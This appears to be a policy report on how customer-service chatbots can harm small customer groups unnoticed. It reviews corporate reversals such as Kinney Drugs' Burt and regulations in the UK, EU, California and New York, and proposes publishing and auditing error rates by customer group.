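If the higher rate is right, waiting would expose the group to about 72 extra critical errors. Sending only payment-plan requests to people would prevent slightly more than that, because the chatbot does well on everything else. If the higher rate is a false alarm, the operator will have used 61 hours of staff time and delayed 720 conversations until a person was available. Even if the operator thought there was only a 10% chance of a real fault, it would use about 8 hours of staff time for each critical error it could expect to prevent. That seems worthwhile when an error may get someone's phone cut off.

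The old bot would need 23 fewer hours, but if T-Tech's difference in repeat contact within 48 hours applied here, it would also lead to about 190 more repeat contacts. The operator therefore sends payment-plan requests to human agents. This doesn't require a label for debt, because the request itself identifies the conversations. If the queue gets too long, the operator will go back to the old bot.

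While people handle these requests, developers look for the fault. To test the repair, they have the chatbot draft the next 315 replies about payment plans. A person checks each draft, including whether the plan it mentions exists, before it goes to the customer. The chatbot takes over again if no more than two drafts contain a critical error. A chatbot with a true critical error rate of 0.7% would fail this test more than a third of the time, so if the chatbot narrowly fails, more drafts should be checked before anyone concludes that the repair didn't work.

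### What has triggered real reversals

Several companies reversed or corrected their use of customer-service AI in 2025 and 2026. The published accounts mention complaints, falling quality and staff pressure, but none mentions a breakdown by customer group.

Some of these reversals were smaller than the headlines suggest. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that Klarna's chief executive blamed "lower quality" on too much attention to cost. But by November, Klarna's assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the beginning of the year (CXM, 2025). Commonwealth Bank in Australia cancelled 45 job cuts in August 2025 and told Information Age that its assessment of the roles had been wrong. The bank had said its voice bot was reducing calls, but according to the staff's account in the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, calls were rising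 and team leaders had to answer phones. Neither account reports that the bank withdrew the bot.

Two other companies acted on what customers noticed. The supermarket group Woolworths described most feedback on its assistant as "very positive", but removed some of its scripted chat after complaints that it seemed to pose as human, according to CDO Magazine's *Woolworths Group Tweaks AI Chatbot After Customers Criticize “Human” Persona* (2026). Who Gives A Crap, which sells toilet paper, shut down its AI agent over an error affecting one customer. A mistyped email had halved the number of rolls in the customer's subscription, and the agent confirmed the wrong number. Mitchell reports that the company sent a correction and fixed the cause. Because the error affected only one customer, neither an average nor a breakdown by group would have revealed it.

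The case closest to hidden group harm is Kinney Drugs, a pharmacy chain in Vermont and New York that introduced a phone assistant called Burt in May 2026. Kinney Drugs warns in its terms that Burt's answers may be wrong "due to the nature of generative AI" and that the company doesn't independently verify them. A director praised Burt for reducing calls to the pharmacy. But *A pharmacy chain in Vermont implemented AI for efficiency* (Alfred, 2026) includes accounts from nearly a dozen customers of delays, wrong doses and unwanted refills. One had four bottles of a medicine she took twice a week. Some customers switched pharmacies or went in person, but rural customers without transport couldn't easily do either.

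After about three months, Kinney went back to its touch-tone phone menu and made Burt's refill texts opt-in, VTDigger (2026) reports. One customer said most of the chain's customers were old or ill and didn't want to deal with robots. That may be why the complaints were so strong, but a dozen interviews aren't enough to show whether older or rural customers got more wrong refills than others. Kinney could have found out by comparing refill errors by age and area before and after May.

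## Meeting regulators' requirements and letting outsiders check

Customers and regulators usually can't compare a chatbot's results for different groups, because the operator holds the records. Few rules require the operator to make that comparison. Most require a policy, a notice or a way to reach a person, and an operator can provide all of these without knowing how well its chatbot serves any particular group.

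| Rule | Whom it covers | Main requirements | Results by group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom's General Conditions C4 and C5 | UK telecoms providers | Ways to complain, and a policy on vulnerable customers | No, but the policy must cover monitoring |
| Consumer Duty | UK financial firms | Monitoring what happens to customers | Yes, but firms needn't publish them |
| EU AI Act, for ordinary chatbots | Developers of AI systems that talk to people | Telling people they are dealing with AI | No |
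| Spain's customer-service law | Large firms and providers of basic services | A person on request, prompt answers to calls | No |
| California's AB 1609 | Firms with revenue above $500 million a year | A person on request | No |
| New York City's proposal | Any firm doing business in the city | Disclosure, usable help, yearly counts | No |

### UK telecoms and finance

Every UK telecoms provider must follow Ofcom's General Conditions. Condition C4 covers complaints and, according to Which?, requires providers to keep several contact channels open. The condition helps only customers who know that something has gone wrong.

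C5 addresses hidden harm more directly. A provider must publish and follow a policy for treating vulnerable customers fairly, including those whose vulnerability it should reasonably know about. The policy must explain how the provider will monitor and evaluate its dealings with these customers. But C5 doesn't require a particular measure, separate results for chatbots or publication of the findings. A provider could probably comply by surveying the customers on its register once a year, which would miss everyone else.

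The words "should reasonably know" could matter a great deal for chatbots. A customer who types that they have lost their job has told the provider in writing, whether or not the chatbot reacts, so the provider would find it hard to argue later that it had no way of knowing.

Ofcom set out its current view on 25 September 2026 in *Exploring what impact the adoption of AI could have on the experience*, concluding that its rules give firms "sufficient certainty to invest and innovate responsibly". That conclusion doesn't establish that the rules protect every group of customers. Ofcom also expects AI to raise new regulatory problems soon, for example over transparency, accountability and consent. The trade body techUK had noted in *Ofcom invites industry input on the impacts of AI in telecoms* that Ofcom's early analysis raised the question of whether protections for vulnerable customers were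 still fit for purpose.

Ofcom describes its regulation as technology-neutral, meaning it regulates what happens to consumers rather than which technology a firm uses. This is sensible, since a wrong answer about a bill does the same damage whether it comes from a chatbot or a person. But the approach depends on knowing what happens to consumers, and overall figures can't show that for small groups.

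Under the Equality Act 2010, a service provider can discriminate without intending to if a practice puts people who share a protected trait at a particular disadvantage and the provider can't justify it. Providers must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled customers. The Act doesn't require a private operator to measure its chatbot's results by group, but those results could be the main evidence in a claim.

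The Consumer Duty, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) introduced in 2023, goes further. Financial firms have to monitor the outcomes their customers get, check whether any group does worse than other customers with the same product, and deal with any problems they find. Each firm's board must review the results at least once a year. The Duty doesn't require equal results or specify which groups to compare, and the board's report isn't public.

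A bank therefore has a duty to check whether its chatbot serves people in debt worse than other customers, while a telecoms operator only needs to have a policy. Some operators are subject to both regimes. If a mobile company sells handsets on regulated credit, the Duty can cover a conversation about the handset loan but not one about the airtime bill, even when the same chatbot handles both. The simplest option for such a company is to apply the stricter standard to all its conversations.

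### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes few requirements on ordinary support chatbots. Since 2 August 2026, developers have had to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned systems that exploit people's age, disability or economic situation to distort their behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. That ban might cover a chatbot that pressured people in debt into expensive contracts, but probably not one that only misunderstood them more often than other customers.

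The Act does require developers to tell the firms that use their systems, where appropriate, how well the systems perform for particular groups of people, but only if the systems are "high-risk". A chatbot that explains bills isn't high-risk, but a system that decides whether a customer is creditworthy generally is. Under this year's amendments, these duties apply to most systems on the high-risk list from December 2027. If an operator lets its support chatbot run its own credit checks before offering a payment plan, the chatbot may become subject to the stricter high-risk rules.

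National laws can require more. Spain's Law 10/2025 gives large companies and providers of basic services, including telecoms, until late December 2026 to comply. They must then let customers speak to a person on request and answer 95% of calls within three minutes. The call target applies to all customers together, so a company could meet it even if every caller who waited longer belonged to one group, such as those who need an adviser who speaks another language.

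### California's new right

From 1 January 2027, a California law requires businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue to let customers whose account address is in the state ask for a human agent (CalMatters, *AB 1609*, 2026). During business hours, the business must make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to give them an appointment within one business day. Once an agent has answered, the business must also try to avoid putting the customer on hold for more than 15 minutes at a time or an hour in total.

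Much of this may not apply to telecoms operators, because the law exempts services that are subject to the state's telecoms rules, General Order 133, as long as the firm complies with those rules. An operator would have to check which of its services are exempt to know where the right to a human applies.

Only public prosecutors can enforce the law. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. A firm can show good faith by adopting "commercially reasonable" standards designed to achieve compliance, so it isn't automatically in breach each time a customer waits 20 minutes.

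Earlier drafts were stricter. One required access to a person within five minutes and a complaints process for customers who couldn't reach one. The complaints process would have helped find underserved groups, but the final law omits it. In an April letter, a business coalition led by the state's chamber of commerce warned that the bill would raise costs, stress staff and compromise service (CalChamber, 2026). The coalition also objected that the bill wasn't limited to paid services and that its geographical reach was unclear. The final text covers only paid services and uses the account address to determine who counts as a Californian.

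### New York City's proposal

On 20 October 2026, New York City proposed rules that would also cover smaller firms. According to Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, they would apply to any company doing business in the city whose customer service is all or "substantially all" automated. Fines would start at $525 and reach $3,500 from the third violation. The city scheduled a public hearing for 19 November. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* explains that firms would have to tell customers at the start that they weren't dealing with a human, even if the system was only a phone menu.

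Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, says the proposal would require firms to connect people to a human quickly when a chatbot can't help. The draft seems more flexible. Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, explains that the city would presume a firm with no route to a person was breaking the rule, but the firm could try to prove otherwise. If nobody was free, the firm could offer one of seven alternatives, such as an email address or a callback.

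Two parts of the draft cover the quality of the help as well as how customers reach it. Under the first, a firm would commit a deceptive practice if it promised customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably gave customers irrelevant or wrong information. The second would require firms to count, at least once a year, how many automated interactions they resolved without a transfer to a person, and how many involved a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours.

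The second count measures a form of repeat contact, so it is a useful check on the first. But both are aggregate figures. Suppose 30% of an operator's interactions involve a customer returning within 72 hours. If the share rose to 60% for a group with 4% of the traffic, the overall figure would rise only to 31.2%. Requiring the same two counts by age band or type of request would add little work, because the firm would already be collecting the data.

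The city's case for the rule relies on a 2023 Gartner survey, according to Brinsa. Among chatbot users in the survey, 58% of returns and cancellations were resolved, compared with 17% of billing disputes. A single resolution rate would have hidden how rarely billing disputes were resolved.

The logs the draft requires would show whether a customer reached a person, joined a queue or received an alternative. Brinsa's site, Chatbots Behaving Badly, points out that they wouldn't show whether that person then corrected the charge.

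### What a right to a human can't fix

A right to reach a human helps people who know they are stuck, some of whom will be in serious trouble. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), endless automated replies can be especially harmful to people with urgent or sensitive problems, including disputed debts.

But customers who believe a wrong answer have no reason to ask for a human agent. Suppose 360 of a group's 2,400 conversations go wrong in a week. In 200 of them the chatbot's reply is obviously useless, and in the other 160 it is plausible but wrong.

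| Hypothetical result | Useless reply | Plausible but wrong reply |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 200 | 160 |
| Share of customers who ask for a person | 80% | 5% |
| Customers who ask | 160 | 8 |
| Customers left with the error | 40 | 152 |

If a person helps everyone who asks, the number of customers left with an error falls from 360 to 192, but nearly four-fifths of those 192 don't know they have a problem. A customer whom the chatbot never told about the social tariff, for example, would go on paying full price.

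The right to ask for a person only helps customers who feel able to use it. If only half of the customers with useless replies felt able to ask, perhaps because they found phone calls in English difficult, 60 fewer people would get help. An operator should record how often each group asks for a person and how often those requests succeed. A low rate of requests could mean that the chatbot serves the group well or that people in the group don't know they can ask, so the operator has to compare it with the group's error rate.

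Politicians have more reason to act on failures that people notice, and hardly anybody complains about a discount they never heard of. Rick Chavez Zbur, who wrote the California law, called it "probably the most popular bill that I had last cycle" and said that everyone had complaints about customer service, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026).

An operator can do better by offering to transfer customers to a person before they ask, at least when a conversation mentions debt, bereavement or a lost emergency connection. This would still miss people who don't mention their circumstances. It also wouldn't catch wrong answers about ordinary tariffs, which only reviews and checks against later bills would find.

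### Where Which? and the industry disagree

Despite their disagreements, Which? and Comms Council UK both want customers to know when they are talking to AI and to have a clear route to a person. Both would also like Ofcom to publish guidance.

Which? connects its requests to existing General Conditions. It wants providers to design chatbots that vulnerable customers can use, and to include the steps they take to do this in their vulnerability policies. It worries that firms will cut human support as chatbots spread, and cites a Mintel survey in which 82% of consumers preferred to speak to a human. That preference is a good reason to keep other channels open, though it isn't evidence that chatbots give worse answers. Which? also asks Ofcom to work with the UK's competition and data-protection regulators, and to publish guidance on AI agents, as the competition regulator has.

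Comms Council UK, a trade body, sees no clear case for new AI-specific conditions. It argues that existing rules require accurate information and fair treatment, and that heavy or highly technical duties could favour the largest providers. Many small firms buy their chatbots from suppliers and couldn't inspect the underlying models even if a rule required it. Comms Council UK wants any new rule to target a clearly identified harm that existing rules can't address.

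Comms Council UK, an industry trade body, goes further than California's law in one way on access to people. It thinks customers should be able to reach a human when they ask, and also when they are or may be vulnerable, or when a decision involves disconnection, debt or a serious complaint. It suggests that Ofcom give examples of cases that AI shouldn't handle alone. This would help some customers who would never ask for a person, if operators could recognise them. The trade body admits that AI may miss subtle signs of vulnerability that a trained person would notice.

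The main difficulty is that the industry wants evidence of harm before regulators make a rule, and evidence about small groups is hard to get. Most of it is in operators' own records, and the low number of complaints is weak evidence about errors that customers don't notice. Asking for evidence is reasonable, since a badly designed rule can also do harm. But if regulators wait for evidence that operators don't have to look for, harm to a small group could continue indefinitely.

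Neither organisation asks operators to report results by group. Ofcom could make the monitoring part of C5 more specific by asking providers to compare outcomes for vulnerable customers with those for everyone else, on every channel. This duty wouldn't have to mention AI, so it would be technology-neutral, as the industry wants. It would also show whether customers do any better with human staff than with chatbots.

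The burden on small providers would be lighter than it sounds. A firm with 500 conversations a week would have about 20 from a group with 4% of the traffic. If a reviewer needed five minutes for each, reading all of them would take less than two hours a week. The firm couldn't calculate a precise fault rate from so few conversations, but it could find individual faults.

### What an operator could publish

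An operator can act before a rule requires it to. This hypothetical extract from a quarterly report assumes that reviewers picked conversations at random from each group.

| Hypothetical group | Conversations | Reviewed | Critical errors | Rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind on payments | 31,200 | 900 | 18 | 2.0% (1.2–3.1%) |
| Aged 75 or over | 62,400 | 900 | 9 | 1.0% (0.5–1.9%) |
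| Writing in Welsh | 1,560 | 120 | 0 | 0% (0–3.0%) |
| Dialect speakers | unknown | none | unknown | not measured |
| In none of the measured groups | 690,000 | 1,500 | 9 | 0.6% (0.3–1.1%) |

The intervals show that the true error rate for Welsh speakers could be as high as 3.0%, even though their measured rate suggests they get the best service. They also show that the evidence of a problem is much stronger for people behind on payments. The row for dialect speakers contains no result, but it may be the most useful one to an outsider, because without it the lack of any reported problem could look like good news.

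A reader would need some other information to interpret the table:

- The written rule for a critical error, and any changes to it since the last report.
- How the operator identified each group, and how many members it probably missed.
- Which conversations it left out, including those that customers abandoned before the first answer.
- If a model judge did any of the grading, its catch rate and false-flag rate for each group.
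- The old system's figures, and the dates on which the model or its instructions changed.

An operator that rents its chatbot may be unable to produce this unless its contract gives it the conversation records and advance notice of model changes. Comms Council UK reports uncertainty about how providers and suppliers share responsibility. The New York draft would partly settle that question for firms in the city because, Brinsa reports, it would stop them from defending a violation by pointing to the technology they used. Operators elsewhere would be wise to assume that they can't use that defence either, and to negotiate access to records and notice of changes before they sign.

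### Letting someone else check

The weakness of publication is that the operator assesses its own chatbot. An outside auditor could redraw the sample, have new reviewers grade some of the conversations without seeing the first verdicts, and recalculate the figures.

New York City's Local Law 144 makes employers who use certain automated hiring tools commission an independent audit each year and publish a summary of the results by sex and by race or ethnicity. Auditors may leave a category out of the main comparison if it makes up less than 2% of the data. A chatbot law with the same threshold would let an operator leave out the Welsh speakers in the example, who account for 0.2% of conversations.

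The other is enforcement. The city's consumer department says in its *Advocacy Testimony Impact of Automation Intro 1066* that it hasn't received many complaints under the law. That could be because employers comply, or because applicants don't know about the software and so can't complain that an audit is missing. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Some of the rest may not have used tools that the law covers, but outsiders couldn't tell which. An audit rule for chatbots would need a public list of the firms it covers and a regulator that checks them without waiting for complaints.

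Outsiders can also test a chatbot without seeing any customer records, as Harvey and colleagues did with Amazon's Rufus. Comms Council UK suggests that AI could check chatbots' replies through a kind of "mystery shopping", in which testers pose as customers. It says this might help Ofcom check compliance. Ofcom could ask every large operator for a set of test accounts with known bills and missed payments, then send each chatbot the same requests in several wordings. Operators would have to agree not to treat the test accounts differently. Like an operator's own tests, these wouldn't show how many customers a fault affects.

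A regulator can also combine results from several operators. If five operators each reviewed 120 Welsh conversations and found no critical errors, the upper limit for all five together would fall from 3.0% to about 0.6%. This is another average, so one operator could still have a much higher error rate than the other four.

### Privacy, secrecy and gaming

The privacy objection is strongest for the smallest groups. If a report showed that one recently bereaved Welsh-speaking customer had complained about the chatbot, someone who knew them might recognise them. Operators can withhold very small counts or combine figures from several quarters, but then the public learns least about the groups to whom harm is easiest to hide. An auditor who sees the unpublished totals can partly make up for this.

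The EU's exception for using sensitive data to find bias doesn't allow other parties to see the data, so an operator that relies on the exception can't send an auditor a file of customers' ethnicities. The auditor could instead write the analysis and watch the operator's staff run it, taking away only the totals. This requires more trust in the operator, which could alter the data beforehand.

Commercial secrecy is a weaker objection to publishing error rates by group, because these rates don't reveal a chatbot's instructions, model or running costs. Ofcom already publishes named operators' complaint figures and call waiting times, and T-Tech and Nubank have published far more about how their chatbots work than a report of error rates would contain.

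But honest reporting could still hurt an operator. If it reported a 2.0% critical error rate for people in debt while its rivals reported nothing, a newspaper might call it the worst even though it was only the first to measure. Its lawyers might also worry that the figures would help someone sue. These are good reasons for an individual operator to stay silent, so they are also good arguments for a rule that makes all large operators report in the same format at the same time. A legal department that advises against measuring should also consider how that decision would look if the harm came out anyway, especially if it affected customers the operator should have known were vulnerable.

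It is harder to stop operators from gaming their figures. An operator could improve its error rates by defining critical errors more narrowly, handing off difficult conversations or changing which customers each group includes. Suppose customers who have missed two payments account for 1% of conversations and have an error rate of 6%. The operator then widens the group to everyone who finds the bill hard to afford, which raises its share to 5% of conversations. If the added customers have an error rate of 1%, the group's rate falls to 2%, even though nobody's service has changed.

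Several precautions would make this harder. The operator could fix its definitions before the quarter starts, report results under both the old and new definitions for a year after any change, and let the auditor choose which conversations to review. It should also report what happened to customers it handed off, so that moving a hard case to a queue doesn't count as an improvement. Outside testers should keep some test requests secret and replace them regularly, because developers could otherwise fix only the wordings on the test.

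A determined operator could still get round these precautions, but it would be easier to catch than one that publishes only an automation rate, because an auditor would have definitions, samples and earlier figures to compare. As a first step, operators could publish a short table like the one above and give Ofcom or an independent auditor confidential access to the detail. This would be cheaper than a full public audit, and it would give Ofcom the evidence it has said it will act on, whether or not that evidence shows harm.
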